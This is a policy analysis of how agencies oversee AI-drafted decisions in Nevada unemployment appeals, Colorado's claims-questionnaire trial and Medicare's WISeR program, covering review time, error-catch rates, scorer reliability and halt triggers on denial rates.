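After launch, the main protection is the referee's signature. "We have to have human review with everything that we do," Sewell told the Nevada Independent. Because a person can only read so fast, this rule also caps the number of rulings, whether or not anyone intended it to.

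An agency spokesperson estimated in 2026 that reviewing a draft takes 10 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a referee with six hours a day for reviews can finish 12 to 36 drafts, and one who signs 50 in that time cannot have spent ten minutes on each. The system takes about five minutes to write a draft, but this doesn't affect the limit because the referee can work on another case while waiting.

In 2025, however, Stanfield put the referee's check at only three to five minutes. How much the cap holds back depends on whether his figure or the spokesperson's is used. The last column of this table uses the old backlog of 40,000 to show the possible effect in a crisis.

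| Referee's time per ruling | Rulings in six hours | Referee-days to write up 40,000 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (average without the tool) | 2 | 20,000 |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 3,333 |
| 10 minutes | 36 | 1,111 |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 556 |
| 3 minutes | 120 | 333 |

Even the slowest review in the table saves a great deal of work on an average case. But some simple cases took only 10 to 15 minutes to write up without the tool, and a review of 10 to 30 minutes may take longer. Skip Daly, a Democratic state senator, doubted the promised savings for this reason. He also expected the checks to weaken with time: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

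Before the launch, Morgan Shah, a lawyer for claimants at Nevada Legal Services, took the argument further, telling Gizmodo that the agency would only save the time it hoped for "if the review is very cursory". Her claim is too strong for cases that used to take three hours, since half an hour of careful checking would still save most of that time, but it fits Stanfield's three-minute figure well.

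In ordinary times, hearings limit the number of rulings more than signing does. If an average hearing takes an hour, a referee who spends three hours writing each ruling finishes one and a half cases in a six-hour day. With a 20-minute review instead, the same referee finishes four and a half, far below the ceiling of 12 to 36. Even with two-minute reviews, the daily total would stay below that ceiling, so an agency should watch the time spent on each ruling as well as the total.

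The cap comes under strain when heard cases pile up, or when someone who missed the hearing signs the draft. Weekly claims in Nevada rose from about 20,000 to 200,000 in 2020, and Stanfield presents the system as preparation for the next such emergency. A manager could then clear the queue about three times faster by letting reviews shrink from ten minutes to three, and the process would not halt. A cap of 500 fraud findings in Michigan would have blocked the 501st, but a referee who speeds up signs more rulings, each with a valid signature.

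DETR could turn the implied limit into a real one by having the software refuse to release a referee's 37th ruling of the day, or any ruling signed within ten minutes of opening the draft. A referee can leave a document open and make coffee, so a timer proves only that there was enough time to check. But it would remove the most obvious way to cut corners, and a manager who wanted to lift the limit in a crisis would have to do it openly. (Some officials now argue that agencies can no longer afford a human signature on every output.)

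### How many wrong drafts referees catch

If 10% of the drafts are wrong and referees catch 80% of those, 1,000 appeals will produce 100 wrong drafts and 20 wrong rulings. If referees catch half, there will be 50 wrong rulings. The error rate is still uncertain after a trial in which 90 of 100 cases are right, so with an 80% catch rate, the number of wrong rulings could be anywhere from about 11 to 35.

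Whether 20 wrong rulings per 1,000 is a lot depends on how often referees err without the tool, which DETR has not published either. Amy Perez, who worked on unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the U.S. Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only if they are at least as good as a person. If unaided referees get 2% of appeals wrong, the tool saves time without reducing accuracy. If they get 1% wrong, it doubles the errors. If they get 5% wrong, the tool would reduce errors as long as referees caught more than half of its mistakes.

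All of this depends on how often referees catch errors in the drafts, which nobody has measured in Nevada. Dina Neal, a Democratic state senator, said in August 2026 that there had been no review of cases where the system failed or where automation bias may have occurred. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, argues in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* (2026) that automation bias will turn the referee's review into a formality. He cites lawsuits over health insurers' software in which doctors were said to have spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. That figure is evidence of how fast people can sign, but it doesn't measure how many errors they missed, and Driscoll gives no rate for language-model drafts.

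The records from Michigan and the Home Office do not give a catch rate either. Nobody knows how many faulty fraud findings Michigan's investigators stopped, and British officials may have noticed far more faulty summaries than they reported. Colorado's randomised trial of AI help for adjudicators is a better source of evidence on how people work with such tools.

Nevada's referees may do better than the asylum officials because they took part in the hearing and, as Stanfield put it, "they know what they're looking for". A referee who remembers a worker explaining that her shifts were cancelled will probably notice a draft that says she quit. Having attended the hearing helps much less in spotting a wrong citation, particularly since DETR also presents the tool as a way for referees to find laws they have never seen before. A referee who first learns of a statute from the draft is unlikely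 to know that a different one applies.

The process also discourages disagreement, because a referee who objects to a draft has to revise the ruling and then faces an inquiry into the discrepancy, while one who signs is finished. Driscoll expects the referee who keeps rejecting drafts to become the office bottleneck. DETR could reduce this pressure by giving referees more workload credit for correcting a draft than for accepting one, and by investigating a sample of agreements as well as the disagreements.

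Uncaught errors may also spread. Nevada DETR describes referees' decisions and feedback as material for refining the system. If the agency adds newly signed rulings to the database of earlier appeals, a mistake that one referee missed can appear in a later draft as a signed precedent. The error would then repeat in similar cases instead of varying from case to case.

### Corrections as a halt trigger

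The inquiries into discrepancies could give DETR a running count, which the Home Office lacks, of how often officials overrule the tool. A rise in that count would suggest that the system has got worse, perhaps after Google changed the model. A fall is harder to interpret, because it could mean better drafts or less careful checks.

If 10% of drafts are wrong and referees catch 80% of those, they should correct about 8 in every 100. Two or fewer corrections in 100 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. An agency could therefore set halt triggers for both unusually high and unusually low correction rates, and send in auditors when referees suddenly correct very few drafts. The planned oversight is much slower. A governance committee was to meet weekly during development and quarterly after launch, and a referee who signs four rulings a day issues about 250 in a quarter.

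DETR could measure the catch rate by planting errors. Staff would insert a wrong statute or a false date into a draft, see whether the referee corrected it, and stop the ruling before it went out. If referees caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, which DETR has from drafts its staff rejected during testing.

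Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. To find other kinds, a second referee would have to decide a random sample of appeals from the recording and the documents, without seeing the draft. Writing each decision takes three hours, so 100 cases would take 300 hours, plus the time to listen to the hearings. Some differences would be honest disagreements in close cases, so the agency would also need to know how often two referees disagree when neither has a draft.

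### What legislators want

Neal's first objection is that the state never asks claimants for consent. "You're contracting a Nevada citizen's rights without their consent, without their knowledge," she said of the deal with Google. DETR answers that the data stays in the continental United States and that the state controls the encryption keys. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and considered the platform itself secure. He was more worried that reviewers would trust the drafts too much.

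Asking claimants for consent would do little to prevent errors, but telling them that software drafted the ruling could help. Nevada claimants are better placed than asylum seekers in Britain to spot a false fact, because they receive the ruling. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgment on questions of fact with its own. An invented fact that the referee misses may therefore survive a court challenge. A claimant who knew about the software would have a reason to compare the ruling with the hearing at once, while there was still time to ask the referee to look again.

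On 27 August 2026 an interim legislative committee approved Neal's request to draft a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions, for the session beginning in February 2027. Edgar Flores, the committee's chair, said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a human during their appeals. He did not tie those complaints to the Google system, and referees still hold the hearings. Republican Assembly member Lisa Cole worried that the bill might conflict with President Trump's executive order against state regulation of AI. Neal replied that an executive order does not necessarily bind a state.

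Neal expects the agencies to tell the legislature that everything is fine, and she intends to ask for an audit when they do. The auditors will need the original drafts as well as the signed rulings to see what the referees changed. If DETR keeps only the signed rulings, nobody will be able to work out how often referees caught errors in the drafts during the first year.

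## Colorado's trial of AI help with unemployment claims

Magesh and colleagues report the results of a Colorado trial that tested how a language model changes officials' work by giving it to them in some weeks and not in others. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment (CDLE), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, worked on the trial with the U.S. Department of Labor and Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab).

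Colorado's model helps at an earlier stage than Nevada's. When someone claims unemployment pay, an adjudicator checks whether they earned enough and whether they lost the job through no fault of their own. If the claimant's and employer's accounts conflict or leave something out, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. A man who quit might mention in passing that his workplace was short-staffed and unsafe, and his claim may depend on whether the adjudicator asks about it.

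The researchers chose this step after watching adjudicators work. Many kept their own banks of questions in spreadsheets, copied one into the case system and adapted it to the claim. Newer staff found it hard to know what to ask.

### How the assistant and the trial worked

The researchers built the assistant in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they could test it on old claims without affecting claimants. The sandbox held records on more than 3.3 million questions about why a job had ended. Claimants' records had to stay inside it, so the researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

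The assistant consists of two copies of LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned each copy by training it further on examples of one task. One copy reads the claim and the employer's reply and lists topics to follow up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks from the list and can type extra instructions. The other copy then drafts questions, and the adjudicator edits them, deletes them or adds more.

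To train the drafting model, the researchers needed instructions paired with the questions they should lead to, but the archive held only the questions. They had three larger models read old questions and write instructions that could have produced them, then trained the drafting model on 46,000 of these pairs. The questions came only from adjudicators whom CDLE's managers considered among the most experienced, so the assistant imitates those adjudicators.

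In the trial, eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. Each handled ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the assistant and weeks without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without, and none of them had worked on it originally. The trial compared each adjudicator's work with and without the assistant because adjudicators differ so much that comparing two separate groups would have taken far more people than CDLE could spare. One adjudicator was promoted midway and did not finish, so the trial produced 788 questionnaires.

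The researchers also had the model write questionnaires without an adjudicator, and retrieved the ones CDLE had originally sent for the claims.

### Scoring questions without an answer key

Two good adjudicators can ask different questions about the same resignation, so there is no single correct questionnaire to score against. Magesh's team instead asked six scorers from CDLE's quality assurance staff and senior management to compare pairs of questionnaires for the same claim. Without knowing who or what had written them, the scorers judged which questionnaire in each pair would be better to send to a real recipient, on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. They made 1,598 comparisons.

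This method lets the people who judge quality every day define it. Writing the definition down carries a risk. On the Home Office's marking form for asylum summaries, for example, a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score. Magesh and colleagues also cite research on grant applications, in which ranking may have given more reliable results than marking against criteria.

But comparisons don't produce an error rate. If both questionnaires leave out the question about safety, one is still scored as better. To use a halt trigger like "stop if more than 5% of outputs are faulty", an agency would have to add a separate pass-or-fail judgment. All six scorers also came from the agency whose managers had picked the adjudicators for the model to imitate, so they may share the model's blind spots, as Michigan's staff shared the software's method of averaging wages.

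The study does not report how often two scorers agreed about the same pair. This omission matters because unreliable scorers make real differences look smaller. For example, if the assisted questionnaire is better in 65% of pairs and a scorer recognises the better one 70% of the time, the scorer will prefer the assisted one in only 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 56% of pairs.

Raw agreement can mislead too. If two scorers each fail 5 outputs out of 100 but only one output is on both lists, they agree on 92% of the outputs. Two scorers who each failed 5% at random would agree on 90.5%, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An agency that audits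 language-model output should have two scorers mark some of the same cases and publish the kappa as well as the percentage.

### The results

The table shows the main comparisons. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Comparison | Pairs | What the scorers preferred | p |
|---|---|---|---|
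| Model alone against the questionnaire CDLE had sent | 90 | Model 54%, no preference 14%, old questionnaire 31% | 0.1 |
| Unaided adjudicator in the trial against the questionnaire CDLE had sent | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, old questionnaire 26% | 0.001 |
| Adjudicator with model against adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear difference | 0.37 |
| Adjudicator with model against model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with model, strongly | below 0.001 |

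The model did better than the old records, but adjudicators with access to it did no better than those without it. The scorers found large differences in other comparisons, so unreliable scoring probably doesn't fully explain this result. Still, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Its 750 pairs provide much less information than 750 independent cases would, because the same questionnaires appear in several pairs (two assisted and two unaided questionnaires for a claim make four pairs) and all the questionnaires came from eight people.

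Magesh and colleagues call the model's advantage over the old questionnaires significant, which is too strong a word for a p-value of 0.1. They also conclude that, in ideal conditions, the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator, although their scorers preferred the unaided adjudicators to the model alone.

The assistant did not save time either. Adjudicators drafted questionnaires an average of four seconds faster with it, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.8). It sped up some claims that were already quick. On complex claims, adjudicators spent as much time editing the draft as they saved by not writing it. Adjudicators using the assistant asked slightly more questions, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8, but they followed up on 87% of claims with or without it.

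The adjudicators still liked the assistant, and an agency relying only on a satisfaction survey would probably have bought it. All eight called it useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, and five rated its draft questions very good or excellent, but only half thought it saved them time.

Some publicity for the project overstated the trial's findings. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funded the project, described a "tool that speeds up unemployment decisions" in *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, but the trial did not find that the tool sped up decisions. The project also won a national award in 2026. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, the judges singled out its evaluation, which is a better reason to praise the project than the claimed increase in speed.

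Other tools for caseworkers have done better in trials, at least on questions with right answers. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions from clients about benefit rules. Seeing the chatbot's replies improved their accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on hard questions. The company that built the chatbot led the evaluation, together with university researchers. In a separate 14-week pilot with real clients, about 65% of the caseworkers who had access used the chatbot. They sent it an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use fell over time. The trial measured how much the chatbot could help caseworkers who were shown its replies, but the pilot suggests that many would not consult it themselves.

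### What the trial says about human sign-off

The researchers recorded what adjudicators did with each of the model's drafts, which the agencies in Britain and Nevada have not reported. They measured how much text each draft shared with the final version and found that adjudicators sent 22% of drafts unchanged and discarded 1% almost entirely. Adjudicators edited the rest, and the scorers strongly preferred the edited versions. The researchers found little evidence of automation bias.

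That is encouraging for agencies that rely on officials to correct drafts, but it doesn't show what share of faults officials catch. The 22% may have needed no changes, and nobody counted the faults in the drafts before the adjudicators saw them. The adjudicators also knew they were in a trial, had no queue waiting, and used the assistant for only a few weeks, so the trial could not show whether they would check less carefully over time. Colorado's adjudicators had to choose topics before the model wrote anything, so they had already thought about the claim when the draft appeared, whereas Nevada's referees receive a finished ruling.

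### Why an audit needs a control group

In the trial, questionnaires written by unaided adjudicators beat last year's by 30 percentage points (56% to 26%), and those written by the model alone beat last year's by 23. Something about the trial had made people better at the job without any help from the model. CDLE could have missed this and concluded that the model was an improvement if it had compared the model's questionnaires only with last year's.

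The researchers suggest three causes. CDLE chose the participants, who may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator in the archive. The sandbox gave them time and showed them the relevant facts on one screen. And people often take more care when someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The study cannot separate the three. All three would also improve the results of a pilot in a busy agency, and people would credit the tool. Nevada's claim that its assistant cut decision times by up to 75% relies on this kind of comparison with the past.

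The trial may understate what the assistant would add in a recession, when an agency has a backlog and hires hundreds of beginners, because the unaided adjudicators in the control group probably did better in a quiet sandbox than they would with a backlog. The researchers expect the assistant to help most in a recession. They also suggest using a model when people first apply, to point out missing information immediately. RegLab announced in October 2026 that it would develop and test a tool with Colorado and Maryland to streamline enrolment for unemployment insurance.

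The best comparison would run during live work. An agency could randomly choose a tenth of its cases to handle without the tool, and have scorers judge both groups without knowing which cases used it. This takes more cases than an audit that only estimates an error rate. The agency would need to score about 3,200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 8%. A state that decides hundreds of thousands of claims a year has enough cases, but it may not have enough scorers. It could at least look for large differences, since detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 cases in each group.

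*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues for this kind of continuing evaluation on the grounds that fixed benchmarks, demonstrations and short tests reveal little about how a system performs in use. Ho and Martin also worked on the Colorado trial. The trial supports their point about demonstrations, since vendors who presented products during the project talked almost entirely about processing speed.

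The Colorado study also did not measure the outcome that matters most to claimants, the decision on their claims. Scorers judged only the questions. Better questions should lead to fewer wrongful denials, but the researchers did not measure the number of rounds of questions, the time to a decision or the rate of appeals, and left that to future work.

### When officials become more alike

The most hopeful result is that the assistant closed a gap between adjudicators. Two of them said that it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Their unaided questionnaires did worse than other adjudicators'. When they used the assistant, they asked 1.1 more questions on average, and the scorers strongly preferred their questionnaires to unaided ones, both their own and their colleagues' (p below 0.001, 96 pairs).

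If that result holds, claimants' outcomes would depend less on which adjudicator they get. But it comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their answers to a survey after the trial, and someone whose work improved is more likely to say that the tool helped. The trial offers even less support for the suggestion that the tool helps less experienced staff, since all eight participants were relatively experienced.

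Even a solid finding of this kind would be ambiguous. Suppose two adjudicators each overlook an important fact in 10% of claims. If their oversights are independent, both will miss it in only 1% of claims, and a second look by a colleague will catch nine in ten of the first adjudicator's oversights. If both rely on the same list of topics suggested by the model, and the list omits the fact in 10% of claims, both will miss it in those claims and the second look will catch nothing. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but an auditor who measured only how much officials differ would report that the tool had made decisions more consistent.

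Adjudicators in the trial regularly used the suggested topics, although they could add their own. Auditors usually look at cases where officials disagree, so they would miss mistakes that officials share. To find out whether adjudicators had started to leave out the same things, an agency could have someone without the tool re-decide claims on which assisted adjudicators agreed.

One advantage of shared mistakes is that staff who notice one can look for others like it. If the model always ignores complaints about safety at work, for example, they can search old claims for the word "unsafe".

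### Correcting for scorers' mistakes

When an output has a right answer, a pass-or-fail audit can give an error rate, but the scorers' own mistakes distort it. Suppose a tool gets 4% of its outputs wrong. The scorers catch 80% of the wrong outputs but also fail 5% of the good ones, perhaps because they misread the file. Out of 1,000 outputs, they would fail 32 of the 40 wrong ones and 48 of the 960 good ones. The audit would therefore give an error rate of 8%, double the true rate, and a halt trigger set at 6% would stop the tool.

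An agency that knows its scorers' two error rates can work backwards. If *p* is the true error rate, *s* the share of wrong outputs that scorers catch and *f* the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail, the reported rate *r* is

*r* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04, which matches the true 4%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

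The result depends heavily on *f*, as the table shows for an audit that reports 8%.

| Wrong outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly failed | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 3% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 7% | 1.4% |

Because most outputs are good, a small change in how often scorers fail good ones affects the estimated error rate more than a large change in how many bad ones they catch. Agencies tend to worry about the errors that scorers miss, which is right for protecting claimants, but to estimate the error rate they should first find out how often their scorers fail good outputs.

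They can do so by mixing outputs with known answers into the scorers' ordinary work. A senior panel would settle the answers beforehand, and the wrong outputs would be planted errors like those suggested for Nevada. With 400 outputs known to be good, an estimate of 5% for *f* has a margin of about two points either way, so the true error rate could be from 1.4% to 6.5%. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 1,800 such outputs. The correction also increases the audit's ordinary sampling error. A random sample of 400 measures a 4% error rate to within 1.9 points if the scorers are perfect, but only to within 3.5 points with the scorers in the example, even if the agency knows *s* and *f* exactly.

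A control group avoids most of this trouble. If staff without the tool get 6% of cases wrong and the same scorers judge their work, the scorers will report 9.5% for the staff and 8% for the tool. Dividing the reported difference of 1.5 points by 0.75 gives the true difference of 2 points. The subtraction removes the good outputs that scorers fail in both groups, so an agency that wrongly believed *f* to be 3% would still get 1.95 points. An agency unsure of its scorers can therefore measure how the tool compares with its staff much more reliably than it can measure either error rate. The scorers must not know which cases involved the tool, or they may judge the two groups by different standards.

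The correction requires someone to know which outputs are right. Reviewers can check whether a date is wrong or a statute has been repealed. But when scorers disagree about whether a summary is useful, there may be no fact that shows who is wrong, and the agency can only report how often they disagree.

### Language models as scorers

A specialist takes about 72 minutes to check one asylum summary, so agencies have a reason to give the job to another model, which could score every output instead of a sample. Whether its scores are reliable depends heavily on the task.

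Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, tested four models on 1,260 public comments about a U.S. Department of Agriculture rule on what food shops must stock if they accept food stamps. Each model recorded whether the comment supported or opposed the rule and named the comment's main argument. Like a scorer judging a summary, the models had to decide what mattered most in each text, though they were not marking anyone's work. The researchers repeated the exercise with five versions of the instructions.

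The models matched human labels of support or opposition between 91% and 96% of the time on 150 comments. All four agreed on the main argument for only 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers grouped labels with roughly the same meaning. They gave three or four different answers for 78% of comments.

The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 arguments that nutrition experts had drawn up. Full agreement rose to 29.9%, and the models split into two camps on another 49%. Their choices matched the human label between 41% and 70% of the time. Mistral-Medium, which had the best average on support or opposition in the first exercise, scored worst here. An acceptance test that checks only the part with an obvious answer, such as who won the appeal, could therefore lead an agency to choose the model that is worst at the rest.

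Najera and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign that many comments make several arguments at once, and think the expert list suppressed it without resolving it. This seems right for comments that raise both cost and access to food. It is less convincing as an explanation for the whole 1.4%, because the models had to name an argument in one or two words, and grouping similar labels required judging how similar was enough. The study also covers only one rule, and 475 of the comments were near-copies of nine campaign letters.

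The choice of model affected the labels more than the wording of the instructions did. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels from one model under different instructions overlapped by 0.13 on average, while labels from different models overlapped by only 0.03. When an agency uses one model to score another's work, the results therefore depend partly on which model does the scoring. A model from a different maker probably gives a more independent check than the drafting model with new instructions, which may miss the same things it left out of the draft.

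Models may also approve decisions that lack evidence. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Robitschek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading AI platforms on adjudication, using standard retrieval-augmented generation. When the file held too little information to decide, the systems averaged only 15% accuracy. A procedure that made the model list the missing information before deciding reached 89% accuracy over all cases. The two percentages cover different sets of cases, so the gain on incomplete files may be larger or smaller than they suggest. A scoring model that would decide a case without enough information might well approve someone else's decision on the same file.

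These weaknesses matter less if people check the model's scores. Suppose a model with the error rates from the earlier example scores all of an agency's 10,000 outputs in a month. It fails 800, of which 320 are wrong, and passes 9,200, of which 80 are wrong. Human scorers then check a random 200 of the failed outputs and a random 400 of the passed ones. They should find that about 40% of the failed outputs and just under 1% of the passed ones are wrong. Weighting the two groups by size gives an estimated error rate of 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.0087, or 4%.

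The margin of error is about one point, if the human scorers make no mistakes. If they had checked 600 outputs at random without the model, the margin would have been 1.6 points, and they would have needed about 1,500 checks to match the combined method. They would also have found only about 24 wrong outputs, whereas the 200 failed ones alone contain about 80. Because the human checks correct the model's scores, those scores only have to be better than chance at separating good outputs from bad.

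The human scorers should record their verdicts before they see the model's, because an audit that starts from the model's verdict cannot measure how often that verdict is wrong. In a smaller exercise with 40 comments, Najera's team showed a human reader the models' labels after the reader had labelled the comments alone. The reader changed 21 of the 40 labels, and 12 of the changes were to an argument that a model had already assigned. Some of the changes may have been improvements, and the exercise involved only one reader and deliberately included many disputed comments.

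A model that scores outputs can also change when its maker updates it. The reported failure rate could then rise past a halt trigger, or drop below it, even though the audited tool stayed the same. To tell a change in the scorer from a change in the tool, the agency can keep a few hundred old outputs with final human verdicts and have the updated scorer mark them again before trusting its new scores.

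## Medicare's AI review of treatment requests in six states

A halt trigger based on how often a system denies people needs only a count of its decisions, whereas Colorado's researchers needed scorers for every finding about quality. Medicare is the US federal health insurance for people who are at least 65 or have a disability. Since January 2026, private companies using AI have reviewed some treatment requests before Medicare agrees to pay. A count of decisions from the first three months showed that one company had denied more requests than it approved.

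The program, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. About 207,500 people in those states used at least one of the planned services in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, had rarely required advance approval.

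### Who reviews a request

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose one company per state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), a doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records, and the company checks them against Medicare's published coverage rules. Software may approve the request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial.

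After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. They can also treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and appeal if it refuses to pay. A doctor who never asks for approval faces a review of the bill before payment, sometimes by the same company.

This arrangement requires a human to sign off only on adverse decisions, much as Huang and Zhou recommend. But the clinicians work for companies that earn money from denials, whereas Nevada's referees have no stake in who wins. Nobody has published how often the clinicians overrule the software. Two of the companies denied over 20,000 requests in three months. At 15 minutes each, those reviews would take 5,000 hours, enough to occupy about 14 clinicians working six hours a day for 60 days. Two companies could plausibly employ that many, so the number of denials doesn't prove that clinicians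 signed without reading the requests.

It is also unclear what kind of AI the companies use. CMS asked for "artificial intelligence, machine learning, algorithmic decision logic, etc.", which would cover a rule engine as well as a language model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records in March 2026 and wrote in September that "little is known" about the systems. EFF has since published records, including the six companies' applications, which may describe the software, but press coverage has not identified each company's type of AI. WISeR is therefore evidence about controls on automated review, but not about how language models behave.

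Cohere Health says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the program. That would satisfy CMS's rule. But if the software approves the easy cases, clinicians see only the requests it wouldn't approve, and they may expect to deny them.

### What the records show

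CMS expects an answer to a request within 72 hours, but in the first batch of records EFF found one that had waited 83 days. In the same batch, Virtix was the company that denied more requests than it approved. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes the second batch, which runs to over 800 pages and includes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (2026), summarises them.

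| Date of letter, 2026 | Company | What CMS complained of |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| 20 February | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after an extension to 5 February |
| 27 February | Zyter | No decision letters to doctors or patients |
| 17 March | Virtix | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |

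CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer in February, and another from Virtix about six months into the program. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that the order to Virtix concerned the 72-hour limit. As far as the published letters show, Virtix's denials had prompted only a request for information, and a wrongful denial is much harder to prove than a missed deadline.

The companies blamed the rushed start. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Humata's chief executive described "an aggressive rollout" in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. In the same report, Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the programme, said WISeR "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate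 care".

The University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the program, and her figures come from hospitals that bear its costs. The report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. The company initially denied him a steroid injection, and he got approval more than seven weeks after his doctor first applied.

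None of this shows how many of the 20,000 denials were wrong. CMS created the program to deny some requests, and it cites an earlier program that required approval for repeated ambulance trips. An evaluation found that the earlier program had not harmed patients' care or their access to it.

The best independent evidence so far is a research letter in the medical journal JAMA, summarised in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states with the others. Use of the targeted services fell by about 20% after the program began, while services that didn't need approval showed no significant change. The researchers could not tell whether the lost care was wasteful. Some of the fall may also have come from doctors who stopped asking for approval, rather than from denials.

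### A halt trigger on the denial rate

Suppose a company normally denies 15% of requests and handles 500 a week. Its weekly denial rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 500), or 1.6 percentage points. A trigger set three standard deviations above normal, at about 20%, would go off by chance once in several hundred weeks. If a faulty update pushed denials to 30%, the trigger would almost certainly go off in the first week.

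The trigger does not depend on the software's internal workings, so it works equally well for a rule engine, a language model or a team of clinicians. In Michigan, a similar trigger on fraud findings would have fired within weeks.

The difficulty with WISeR was that nobody knew the normal approval rate. In Texas, reviewers approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Approval rates in Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run, often exceed 90%, but those plans cover a different mix of services. To pay the WISeR companies, CMS calculates how often its regional contractors used to refuse each service as medically unnecessary, and it could have used that rate as a rough starting point.

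Even a simple rule, such as "pause and audit if denials outnumber approvals", would have flagged Virtix by the end of March. CMS had the numbers in a status report dated 30 March. Its request for applications lists possible penalties, from extra training to expulsion, but doesn't tie them to specific denial rates. Officials therefore had to decide each time whether a denial rate was high enough to act on, while the company kept working.

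The denial rate can also change when reviewers judge requests the same way as before. CMS plans to exempt doctors who win approval for at least 90% of their requests, which it calls gold carding. Suppose a company denies 160 of 1,000 requests, and only 20 of those denials are among the 400 requests from doctors who qualify for the exemption. Once those doctors are exempt, the company denies 140 of the remaining 600 requests, and its rate rises from 16% to about 23%. The agency should recalculate the normal rate whenever it exempts a group.

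Resubmissions distort the rate in the opposite direction. If a company denies 40 of 100 patients, and 25 of them succeed on a second request, it has denied 40 of 125 requests, or 32%. But it initially denied 40% of patients, and 15% never got approval. An agency should track both patient figures, since a patient approved on a second request may still have waited weeks.

CMS should count approvals and denials itself. Medicare's regional contractors generate a tracking number for each one, so CMS doesn't have to rely on totals from companies whose income depends on them.

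### Errors that cancel out

A stable denial rate can hide many mistakes. If a perfect reviewer would deny 300 of 1,000 requests, a system that wrongly denies 30 and wrongly approves 30 others would also deny 300. A trigger based on the denial rate would not detect these 60 errors.

The number of denials equals the correct number plus wrongful denials minus wrongful approvals, so the trigger responds only to the difference between the two kinds of error. For 1,000 requests and a normal denial rate of 30%, three standard deviations is about 43 cases, and a trigger set at that level would not fire in any row of this table.

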